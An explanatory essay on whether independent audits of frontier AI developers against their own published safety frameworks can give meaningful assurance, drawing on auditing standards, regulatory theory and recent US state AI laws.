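# Audits of AI developers against safety rules they wrote themselves: can they give meaningful assurance?

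## What does it mean to audit a company against rules it wrote itself?

In an audit, an independent party checks what a company has done or reported against a set of benchmarks, then issues a conclusion that other people can rely on. Usually someone other than the company writes the benchmarks. Accountants, for instance, check a company's financial statements against standards that a separate body issues. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish documents on how they will keep their models from contributing to a catastrophe. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), those auditors will check whether a developer complies with its own document, but will not have to judge whether the safeguards in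 it are good enough.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer publishes a rule that it may release a model only if the model scores under 50% on a 200-question test, on which a high score means the model could help somebody build a weapon. A new model answers 98 questions correctly, which is 49%, and the company releases it. An outside auditor then reviews the release and confirms that the company kept its rule.

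Auditors use "assurance" to mean the justified confidence that an independent examiner's conclusion gives to the people who rely on it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the profession's international standards, lists what an assurance engagement needs in its *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025). The guide covers companies' environmental and social reporting, but the list comes from the board's general framework for assurance work.

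An audit needs three parties. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for whatever the auditor examines. The auditor must be independent of the developer and cannot prepare the information that the audit covers. The intended users are the people who will rely on the report, such as customers, insurers, state officials and members of the public affected by the model. If the company is the only reader, the work is consulting, though it may still be useful. An audit also needs a subject (the release decision and the test behind it), criteria (the 50% rule), evidence (test logs, interviews, internal reports) and a written report.

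Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the subject, and choosing them can decide the result before any checking starts. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. A business could do well on one measure and badly on the other in the same year, and an honest auditor could confirm both figures. Our developer could likewise have picked a different test, or a limit of 30%.

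Auditors may assess a company against rules it wrote itself instead of established criteria, which come from law or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process. ICAEW, for example, lists an internally developed code of conduct as one possible benchmark. But the profession expects the auditor to decide first whether the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

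### How sure the auditor is

An audit can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the company complied. This is still less than certainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and gives a negative conclusion, that nothing came to light to suggest the company had failed to comply. The level of limited assurance varies widely, and at its highest is just below reasonable assurance.

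To check the 49% score, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the staff who ran the test, read their internal write-up and collect a signed statement from management. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably want the raw logs, a rerun of the test, and some proof that the company tested the same model it released.

AI audits may need a finer scale of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, covers one system and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the next level, the auditor spends months inside the company, reproduces a sample of its tests, and checks that the audited models match the deployed ones. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deliberate deception. The paper treats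 the top two levels as not yet feasible.

The word "meaningful" also has a professional definition, which is modest. Even limited assurance has to be meaningful, which the IAASB defines as being likely to raise the intended users' confidence "to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential". An auditor who does not expect to reach that level should decline the work. Auditors use professional judgement to decide what counts as more than inconsequential.

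The standard's definition refers to confidence in the information that the company reports, which readers could confuse with confidence that its model is safe. After the audit of the 49% score, a reader can be more confident that the developer obeyed its own rule. The reader should also be more confident that the model is safe to release only if the rule was good, and the auditor did not examine whether it was.

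### Safety frameworks and behaviour specifications

The self-written criteria at issue are mostly safety frameworks, documents in which developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over a system. Statutes call such a document a frontier AI framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve companies have published one. An auditor could also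 use a behaviour specification as criteria. This is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, such as what they should refuse or whose instructions they should follow when instructions conflict. A safety framework mainly binds the company, so an auditor would look for evidence in the company's records and decisions. Auditing against a behaviour specification would require examining what the model does.

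### Compliance and adequacy

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review examines whether a company did what its framework commits it to do, while an adequacy review examines whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, would keep the risk acceptably low.

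In the invented case, a compliance reviewer asks whether the company ran the danger test as it had promised, whether the score was really 49%, and whether the people who approved the release knew it. An adequacy reviewer asks why the limit is 50%, whether a model that answers 98 of the test's questions would give real help to somebody building a weapon, and whether the test covers the hard steps or only the ones in textbooks. Records inside the company can settle most of the compliance questions. Answering the adequacy questions requires outside knowledge about weapons, how people use models, and how much risk the public should bear.

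The two kinds of review can give opposite answers about the same two companies. A second developer might use the same test but set its limit at 20%, then release a model that scores 21%. The auditor would have to report a breach, while the first developer, whose model scored 49%, would get a clean report. Anyone who ranked the models by their audit results would think the first developer's was safer, even though it did far better on a test of dangerous knowledge. The breach is still worth knowing about, since a company that ignores a limit once may ignore it again, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

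Writers on AI policy use the word "audit" inconsistently. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against standards an organisation voluntarily sets for itself, and keep "audit" for the usually more formal checks of compliance with legal duties. The Illinois requirement has features of both, because the law requires the check but the company sets most of what the auditor will check. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" more broadly, to cover verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Someone who supports this broader auditing may not support compliance reviews alone.

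### Two complaints that often travel together

Critics commonly say that AI companies "grade their own homework". A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes this criticism and compares AI with other industries, where an aircraft maker does not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem can fly, a drug company does not have the final say on its clinical trials, and a listed company does not approve its own accounts. The commentary supports a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to carry out the verification.

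The phrase covers two separate complaints. The first is that the company marks its own work. A developer that nobody checks can report a score of 49% when the true score was 58%. An outside auditor solves this problem if the auditor is independent. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may go easy on large clients to keep them, and Brundage and colleagues want research into ways of paying auditors that do not leave them financially dependent on the company they examine.

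The other complaint is that the company writes the rules it is audited against, so it can pass honestly by making them easy to meet. Hiring an auditor, however thorough, doesn't fix this. The auditor could establish beyond doubt that the model answered exactly 98 questions, but the company would still have chosen the limit that result is compared with. The IAASB makes the related general point that criteria unsuitable for one level of assurance are also unsuitable for the other.

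Financial audits of listed companies are an attractive comparison because an outside firm checks the accounts and bodies outside the company write the accounting standards. A law that requires an auditor but lets the AI developer write the criteria adopts only the outside check. Brundage and colleagues seem aware of this. They argue that auditing needs meaningful safety and security standards, and that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the approach a company has already chosen.

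A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework in February 2026, two further versions in April, another in May and a version 3.4 after that. The dates do not show whether the rules became looser or stricter. Frequent revision is not evidence of bad faith, since a framework that never changed would be worrying in a fast-moving field. But unless something outside the framework prevented it, a developer whose model exceeded the limit with a score of 52% could raise the limit to 55% before release and then pass its audit.

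The objection to these audits is that the company sets the standard it is judged against. It can pass by promising little, and an outside auditor's approval may make keeping those modest promises look like proof of safety. Even Homewood and colleagues, who argue for compliance reviews, accept that subjective commitments could set a low bar for certifying a company as safe.

Defenders of these audits answer that outsiders currently have no good way to know whether a developer keeps its word, so finding out is valuable in itself. They add that nobody else yet knows how to write the rules. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes safety benchmarks as still contested and elusive, but it also wants other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

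Defenders of these audits cite the lack of agreed rules, but opponents cite it too. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators that no recognised standards or methods exist for auditing the safety of frontier models, and that an audit against undefined terms "becomes theater". It argued that legislators should therefore drop the audit. The defenders have the stronger argument where a framework contains something as definite as a 50% limit, because an auditor can check that today. But the lack of agreed standards only explains why the company sets the limit itself, and is no reason to think the limit is in the right place.

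### What the reader of the 49% report knows

A reader who trusts the auditor knows that the company ran the test it had promised, did not misreport the score, and did not release a model over the company's limit. If the auditor also checked that the released model was the one tested, the reader knows that the model on the market scored 49%. Any of these claims could have been false, and outsiders could not see whether they were true.

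How useful such an audit is depends on who reads the report. Homewood and colleagues point out that rival developers are among the readers, since some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors release. A rival that wants to know whether other developers are quietly breaking their own rules gets most of what it needs, as does a board member who suspects that managers are ignoring company policy. A state official who wants to know whether the model could help somebody kill people learns much less, because the report does not explain why the company chose 50% as the cutoff or whether the test tracks the ability to do harm. Two more correct answers would have blocked the release, but the official cannot tell whether a model that gave them would be meaningfully more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers run many models at once, some of them only internally,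 so a sound finding about the flagship model can mislead people who apply it to the whole company.

Financial auditing has long had a version of this problem, known as the "expectations gap". The public believes that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors have taken on a more modest task. Under the IAASB guide, auditors are partly responsible for preventing such misunderstandings, and should not accept an engagement that will mislead its users or that leaves out the topics most relevant to those users. In one of the guide's examples, a mining company reports on its progress towards the United Nations' development goals but omits the goal on life below water. An auditor who does not know that the company's production could be contaminating water sources may never think to ask why. The auditor of the 49% score should similarly ask the developer which dangers its framework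 leaves out, and has to word the report so that nobody reads "complied with its release rule" as "safe to release".

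## Why do lawmakers let developers write their own criteria?

A legislature that set the release limit itself, instead of letting the developer choose 50%, would have to know the right number and update it as models changed. American lawmakers have mostly not tried. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework but let them decide much of what it commits them to. Regulators of food, chemicals and mines took a similar approach decades earlier, and scholars who studied it worked out when it makes sense.

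### Rules about methods, results and plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule tells the firm which equipment or methods to use. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the firm decide how to reach it. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan by looking for hazards, choosing its own precautions and checking that they work.

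In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat plants to map their production, find the points where they could control contamination, and set their own limit at each one. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, but a plant does not need approval before it starts. A government could also prescribe a type of refrigerator, or cap the amount of salmonella in the finished meat. Regulators can combine these approaches, as the department did by adding some limits of its own for E. coli and salmonella.

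The best kind of rule depends on what the government can easily find out. Performance-based rules suit harms that a regulator can measure, directly or through a good proxy. Technology-based rules suit industries where firms use similar, stable methods, so one prescription can fit them all for years. Coglianese and Lazer find that the case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. The firm then knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and requiring it to plan makes it use that knowledge. Firms can also look for cheaper or better precautions, and their staff may take the company's own rules more seriously than the government's.

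The harm that frontier AI might do is hard to measure. The Illinois law is about incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and a regulator can't wait for those to happen and then count them. Chemical safety is also hard to measure, because serious accidents are rare and no laboratory test shows that a plant handles its chemicals safely. A developer's test of dangerous knowledge is a proxy for the ability to do harm, but the state official in the earlier example could not tell how closely a score of 49% tracks that ability.

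Variety is a more mixed reason for letting developers write their own criteria. America's chemical-safety rule covers more than 25,000 facilities, whereas the law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies, which build broadly similar products. But Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as variety, and frontier AI changes quickly. Anthropic's framework went through five versions in under a year. A statute that named a particular test could be out of date before the first audit.

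The theory supports letting developers draft their own rules, mainly because the harm is hard to measure and the technology keeps changing, but only if somebody can judge the drafts. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common situation, a firm left alone would neither plan carefully nor carry out a plan that costs it money. The government then has to check both the planning and the implementation. If it cannot evaluate the planning, firms will probably write plans that keep their own costs down.

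The meat inspectors were present at every plant, but they could judge only whether it followed its plan, and they lacked the training to judge the plan itself. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. The sample was under 1% of all plants and may not have been typical. Still, an inspector who only checked whether these plants followed their plans would have missed most of what was wrong, just as a compliance review of an AI developer can miss a danger that the framework leaves out.

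### Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite had already proposed a way to use companies' knowledge without trusting their motives. Under his scheme, the government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment, and the agency may not accept rules that fall below the legislature's minimum standards.

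The company then creates an internal compliance group, which does most of the inspecting. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough enough, and do some spot checks. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, even though the company wrote it.

Our developer would therefore have to submit its 50% limit, and the agency could insist on 30%. If executives later overrode the compliance group's objections and released a model that scored above the approved limit, the group's director would have to report them.

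Braithwaite expected company rules to be easier to enforce because they could be specific. The law often required only that company accounts be "true and fair", and a defendant could always find an eminent accountant to call its accounts fair. A company that had written down exactly how it would value its assets would have less room to argue. Company rules could also change faster. When researchers discover a new cause of cancer in factories, a general rule may take years because every industry objects to something different. Under Braithwaite's scheme, all the companies would have to write new rules at once, and the willing ones would follow theirs while the agency argued with the rest.

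He also thought insiders made better inspectors. At one Australian drug plant he visited, the American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

Parts of the scheme already existed in American coal mining. Companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and the government approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan.

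### What the AI laws keep and drop

The state AI laws keep the first and last steps of Braithwaite's scheme. Developers write the rules, and an Illinois developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, which can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. Supporters of the California law pointed out in *Introducing SB53 info* that no earlier law guaranteed that a company was carrying out its published safety policy.

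The Illinois law includes only part of Braithwaite's internal compliance group. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, update employees monthly on the concerns they raise, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. That should make it harder for middle managers to keep bad news from the top. But going to the state is optional for employees, whereas it would have been mandatory for Braithwaite's compliance director.

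Illinois also requires an outside auditor to do some of the checking that Braithwaite assigned to government inspectors. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. Coglianese and Lazer point out that auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them, so the state has to judge the auditor as well as the company.

None of the three laws requires an agency to approve a framework before it takes effect, so no agency can reject the 50% limit in advance. Approval was Braithwaite's main protection against a company setting itself an easy standard. Without it, punishing breaches can discourage strict rules, because a developer that sets its limit at 20% risks fines that it would avoid with a limit of 50%. Coglianese and Lazer similarly describe firms planning less because they fear the government will make them carry out expensive plans.

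There was a precedent for enforcing companies' own rules without approving them first. The Environmental Protection Agency required oil companies to write plans for preventing spills, and could fine them $5,000 a day for departing from those plans. It read a plan only after a spill. Braithwaite remarked that this went further than his own proposal, because the rules were binding even though no official had ratified them. But a professional engineer had to certify that each plan followed good engineering practice. An AI auditor who checks only compliance gives no such opinion on the developer's framework, and has no comparably settled practice to judge it by.

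Frontier AI looks like a good candidate for government approval of companies' plans, because the criteria are unclear and there are about a dozen companies. Coglianese and Lazer think approval is most useful where the government finds it hard to say in advance what an acceptable plan looks like, and where firms may treat planning as a formality. It becomes too expensive when there are many sites to cover. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the poorly funded US Food and Drug Administration did not.

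It is difficult to find officials who can assess developers' frameworks. Akerman notes that Illinois draws on private expertise because the state's own may be lacking. An agency that approved frameworks it couldn't assess would be officially endorsing whatever limits the companies had chosen, which could be worse than leaving them unapproved. This is a good reason to delay approval, but also a reason to start hiring qualified officials. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe management-based regulation as leaving the government with power "to oversee the adequacy of this internal management". The AI laws have so far adopted only a limited version of that oversight.

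### Speed, politics and disclosure

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes his argument that any effective framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 1047's successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and relies mainly on transparency. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach, arguing that it lets companies experiment while their disclosures give the state the data it needs to address new risks.

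On this view, self-written criteria are a way to learn. Developers try different tests and limits, everyone can read them, and lawmakers can later require the ones that work. California's law provides for some of this by directing a state department to recommend updates every year, as an article in Lawfare explains, but legislators must still act on the recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that Congress can take years to amend a law even when there is general agreement that it should. It adds that transparency and slow standard-setting may not protect the public from a sudden danger. Developers can revise their frameworks quickly, whether to strengthen or weaken them.

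The lighter approach was also easier to pass. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes SB 53 as a watered-down bill meant to avoid alarming industry critics. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that SB 53 had a roughly 75% chance of becoming law that September. Legislators who expect to lose a fight over standards may reasonably settle for disclosure, but their decision to settle isn't evidence that companies will choose good standards.

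Rules written by the state would not be free of company influence either. Braithwaite quotes a former president of the American drug manufacturers' association, who said that his group had commented on 60 proposed regulations in three or four years, and that every one had included a significant part of its suggestions. AI companies draft legislation too. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had written a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a dangerous release. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomes a test that a court can enforce, but warns that regulated parties tend to set standards they can meet. Having the legislature write the rules instead of the company helps only if the legislature has independent advice.

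Akerman offers another defence, comparing the Illinois law loosely to federal securities laws, which make a company tell investors the truth about itself and leave them to decide whether its shares are worth buying. Illinois likewise does not rule on which models are good. A developer's framework is a public statement about how it behaves, and the audit checks whether the statement is true. Akerman also thinks the law would probably survive a free-speech challenge, because developers have to describe their own procedures and do not have to endorse a contested opinion.

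The comparison explains why a legislature might accept self-written criteria without regarding them as a loophole. The comparison works less well for the people a catastrophe would hurt. An investor who dislikes what a company discloses can decline to invest. Someone who dies in an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model, and had no way to decline the risk. Disclosure protects that person only if customers, insurers or officials read the framework and put pressure on the developer. Publishing the framework at least makes that pressure possible. Massachusetts, by contrast, made companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but kept the plans confidential, so a factory's neighbours could not use them to complain.

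### What could go wrong

Braithwaite admitted that companies would write rules to evade the spirit of the law, and that their lawyers would study the drafts more closely than any official. He had no satisfactory answer, except that companies evade every kind of regulation and that simple, specific rules were probably no easier to dodge than complicated general ones. That reply depends on the rules being specific. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a vague one from AI frameworks, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company cannot break. Braithwaite also held that some limits should not be negotiable. He thought the maximum amount of coal dust should be the same in every mine, and that a mine that couldn't meet it should close. Defenders of the AI laws can say that nobody yet knows the equivalent limit for an AI model, but that is a reason to look for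 one.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that as audits spread through British public life, auditors came to examine an organisation's systems of control more than the work being controlled. Systems leave records that an auditor can check, while the quality of teaching or medical care is harder to measure. Organisations respond by producing the records. Some keep this paperwork separate from their real work, which carries on as before, and others let the work shift towards what an auditor can verify. Either way, the public may be reassured by an audit that reveals little about performance.

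If Power is right, audits of AI developers would be full of committee minutes, training records and signed approvals. The auditor of the 49% score would confirm that the right people had approved the test report, but might never ask whether the test was any good. Developers would also come to prefer commitments that are easy to document. The same criticism applies to Braithwaite's scheme, because his government inspectors would spend most of their time checking the company's inspectors.

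Defenders can reply that checking systems is sensible when nobody can observe the outcome directly, which is why Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules. They can add that Illinois auditors must get all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, so they can look beyond the minutes. This reply is fair where a framework specifies a test that the auditor can rerun, but weaker where it commits the developer only to having a committee consider the risks, because the minutes are then most of the evidence.

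In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how courts applied American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work but was vague about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaints procedures and special offices. These became so common that judges began to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates shape what the law means.

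If the same thing happens with AI, most developers will publish frameworks with similar headings and hire similar auditors, and courts will gradually treat this as what a careful company does. The industry's habits would then become the legal standard without any legislature choosing them. A developer whose model had contributed to a disaster could cite its clean audits as proof that it had taken reasonable care, even though no auditor had asked whether its limits were reasonable.

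Defenders can partly answer this objection. Many of the employers Edelman studied could adopt a policy and ignore it, whereas an AI developer that ignores its framework risks a fine and an unfavourable audit report. This makes it riskier to publish a framework the developer doesn't intend to follow, provided the framework contains definite commitments. But if a developer faithfully follows a weak framework, a judge could still mistake that framework for a safe one.

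## When do auditing standards accept criteria the auditee wrote?

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. It lets an auditor use rules that the audited company wrote, but only after deciding that those rules are suitable. The board wrote the standard with accountants in mind, but other competent auditors may use it, and it binds only those who claim to follow it.

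### The five tests

ISAE 3000 defines each of the five characteristics of suitable criteria by the information the criteria produce when applied. The IAASB's non-binding sustainability guide illustrates the characteristics with ordinary business examples.

Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions, so the auditor has to know who will read the report and what they might do with it. Suppose a retailer surveys its customers about its reputation. Investors may not find the result useful unless they know how many customers the retailer asked and how it picked them. Criteria that don't require the retailer to disclose this may not be relevant, even if the survey was sound.

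Criteria are complete if the information prepared using them doesn't omit anything that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. In the guide's example, a manufacturer reports how much of its energy is "green", first for its own plants and a year later for its major suppliers too. The definitions that were complete for the first report are incomplete for the broader second one, because they don't specify which suppliers count as major.

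Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different auditors use them in similar circumstances. They don't have to be exact. For example, a company's method for estimating its market share from competitors' accounts can qualify if it gives a fair indication and readers can see the assumptions.

Neutral criteria produce information free from bias. A company that reports only the flattering answers from a staff survey fails this test, and the criteria may also need to control which questions it asks. According to the guide, criteria are also not neutral if a company changes them arbitrarily between periods to remove bad results.

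The last test is whether the intended users can understand the information. Understandability can conflict with relevance, since the detail that makes a report useful can also make it hard to follow.

The IAASB also rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria. Broad principles are acceptable if they are specific enough, but FRAS Canada's *Suitable criteria*, a guidance note for Canadian auditors, warns that high-level principles may not be. ICAEW's test, devised for laws and regulations, is whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared. If they could, the rule is probably too vague to use alone, and management has to write down how it has applied the rule and why. The auditor's opinion then refers to both the rule and management's explanation.

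Auditors use professional judgement to decide how much weight to give each test, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same framework. Both could also be right if they have different readers in mind, because criteria that suit a regulator may not suit the public.

### Who has to show that the criteria are sound

Auditors may presume that established criteria are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. They cannot presume this about criteria that a company designed for itself.

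The IAASB's guide gives the presumption to criteria that are in law or regulation, or that come from a recognised body with a transparent process. A developer would stretch this rule by claiming the presumption for its own framework on the grounds that a statute requires the framework and an audit of compliance with it. The statute does not put the 50% limit into law if the legislature never saw that limit. By ICAEW's reasoning, a statute that one developer can satisfy with a limit of 20% and another with a limit of 50% is too vague to be the whole of the criteria.

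The auditor therefore has extra work to do before accepting the job. The guide suggests asking management why it needed its own criteria, how it developed them, whether it considered the five characteristics, and whether it worked out what the users need. If the company wrote its own criteria, the auditor may also want to do some of the risk assessment before signing the contract. The guide tells auditors to be particularly sceptical about neutrality, because a company may write criteria that make it look good, on purpose or by accident.

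An AI developer can easily explain why it wrote its own criteria, since nobody else has written any that the industry accepts. It may find it harder to show that those criteria meet users' needs. Under the guide, a company's criteria are more likely to be relevant if they came from a rigorous process with direct input from the intended users and the board. A developer that consulted only its own researchers would have little evidence to show an auditor that its criteria cover what a state official or an insurer wants to know before relying on the report.

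Under ISAE 3000, specially designed criteria are also unsuitable if they lead to information or a report that misleads the intended users. Rules that a developer wrote in good faith are still unsuitable if those users will read "complied" as "safe".

The standard has a weaker check on whether users accept the criteria. It says it is desirable for the intended users "or the engaging party" to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. The engaging party is whoever hires the auditor, which is often the audited company, so a developer could approve its own rules on its readers' behalf. Without any acknowledgement, the auditor can still proceed, but may have to do more work on the criteria and tell readers more about them. Members of the public, who would suffer most from a bad limit, have no practical way to acknowledge the criteria.

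Before accepting an engagement, the auditor must also decide whether it has a rational purpose, and who wrote the criteria matters here too. The IAASB tells auditors to consider who selected the criteria and how much room there is for judgement and bias in applying them. An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users chose the criteria or helped to. However, the sustainability guide lets auditors presume a rational purpose when a law requires the engagement, unless there are signs to the contrary. If AI auditors took the same approach, a legal mandate would give them one fewer occasion to consider who chose the 50% limit, though they would still have to apply the five tests.

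The guide also allows companies to revise their own criteria if they have a justifiable reason and disclose the change clearly. The more mature the criteria are, the more justification a change needs, including an acknowledgement from the intended users. This partly addresses the case of the developer that raised its limit to 55% before release after its model scored 52%. An auditor following the guide would want a reason for the new limit other than the score, and without one should conclude that the criteria are no longer neutral. But a developer can usually give a technical reason, and the auditor would need enough expertise to reject a bad one.

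### Investors, government programmes and internal audit

American securities regulators were stricter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to make listed companies report each year on their internal controls over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. The Commission's first proposal set no criteria for judging those controls, but asked whether it should. Everyone who commented on that point said yes, mostly so that readers could compare companies.

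The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2003), requires management to use a suitable, recognised framework from a body that followed due process, including wide distribution for public comment. The framework must be free from bias, allow reasonably consistent measurement, include everything that would change the conclusion, and be relevant. These four requirements closely match four of the IAASB's five tests. The commission accepted the framework of COSO, an American private-sector committee, but did not require it, and named Canadian and British alternatives.

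Under this rule, companies still design their own controls, and the commission expected them to evaluate those controls in different ways. But a company may not call its controls effective if it has found even one "material weakness", which is roughly a flaw that leaves too much risk of a significant error going unnoticed. Outsiders supply both the framework for judging the controls and the definition of a material weakness.

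Under the commission's approach, an AI developer could choose its own safeguards but not its own test of whether they work. Defenders of self-written criteria can fairly answer that the commission could rely on an existing framework, which COSO had published in 1992, eleven years before the rule, whereas nothing as settled exists for frontier models.

Government auditing standards are less strict about who writes the criteria. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets the rules for American public-sector auditors. The current edition of its *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. Its examples of criteria include "goals, policies, and procedures established by officials of the audited entity", as well as laws, technical standards, expert opinions and the performance of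 similar organisations. Suitable criteria must be relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, and must not cause the auditor to omit significant information.

A developer could correctly cite this list to show that auditing a body against its own policies is normal, but two features of government audits make the practice safer. First, the legislature usually sets a programme's purpose, and officials fill in the details. Second, the auditor is responsible for identifying suitable criteria. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* explains that auditors may use a programme's stated goals or develop additional criteria. An auditor who found that an agency had set itself an easy target could also measure it against a similar agency.

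GAO also treats a control's design as part of its effectiveness. Auditors can assess design alone, design and implementation, or design, implementation and how well the control operates in practice. They must always assess design, because a badly designed control can run as intended and still miss its objective. A review that checks only whether a developer complied with its AI framework doesn't assess whether the framework's controls are well designed.

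Internal auditors, who report to an organisation's own managers and board, come closest to routinely accepting the auditee's criteria. Under the professional standards covered by the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Two Way Mapping* (2024), they must first judge whether management's criteria are adequate, then use them if they are and find others if they aren't. This suits their readers, because a board that wants to know whether staff are meeting the goals it approved should get an audit against those goals.

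Auditing traditions rely more on the auditee's own criteria when the report's readers can change them. Directors can rewrite goals they dislike, and legislators can amend a programme's purpose. Investors in a listed company cannot set its controls, and the commission required an outside framework for reports to them. Most readers of an AI audit cannot set the criteria either, but under the state AI laws those criteria come largely from the company, as they would in an internal audit.

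Under ICAEW's guidance, even well-known frameworks such as COSO's, or the ISO/IEC 27001 standard for information security, are unsuitable for assurance on their own. An auditor can use ISO/IEC 27001 only after somebody has turned it into objectives specific to the company. Some company-written detail is therefore unavoidable, and critics who object to any self-written criteria are asking for more than ordinary assurance work provides. But most of ICAEW's examples of internally developed criteria refer to something outside the company. For instance, a firm's anti-bribery criteria follow Ministry of Justice or OECD guidance, and its risk-management criteria draw on an international standard. A few examples, such as the criteria for general management processes, refer only to objectives the company set, and these are the closest match to an AI safety framework.

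### Two clauses put to the tests

The invented developer's 50% rule is precise. The phrase "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes from real AI frameworks, is less precise. If the developer's framework contained both, its auditor would have to decide whether to accept them as criteria.

The 50% rule is relevant to a rival or a board member who wants to know whether the developer obeys its own limits. For the state official, it resembles the retailer's survey, because the score is an uncertain measure of the danger the official cares about. The rule may be relevant to the official only if it also requires the developer to explain that uncertainty.

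Part of the uncertainty is statistical. If the 200 questions are a random sample of those the developer could have asked, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. A model that would answer 49% of all such questions correctly would still score 50% or more on about four in ten new tests of the same length. The larger uncertainty is whether answering questions correctly predicts real help with a weapon, which no formula can determine. A developer that published the margin of error and its reasons for choosing 50% would have a much stronger case that its criterion is relevant.

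Whether the rule is complete depends on what the developer uses it to claim. It may be enough to support the narrow claim that the released model passed the test. If the developer cites the result as evidence that it manages catastrophic risk, the rule has the same gap as the green-energy definitions, because it doesn't cover cyberattacks or loss of control. Even the narrow claim needs details that a one-line rule leaves out, such as whether the developer tests the model before or after adding safeguards and how many attempts the model gets at each question.

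The rule's reliability also depends on those details. Two auditors will agree if they count the same 98 correct answers, but they may disagree if they rerun the test with different instructions to the model. With a score so close to the limit, a difference of two questions would change the verdict. The rule is reliable if the framework fixes the testing procedure in advance.

To judge whether a rule is neutral, the auditor has to look into its history. A limit that the developer set a year before the model existed is better evidence of neutrality than one it set the week after an early version scored 47%. The auditor should also find out whether the developer ran several tests and adopted the one with the most favorable result.

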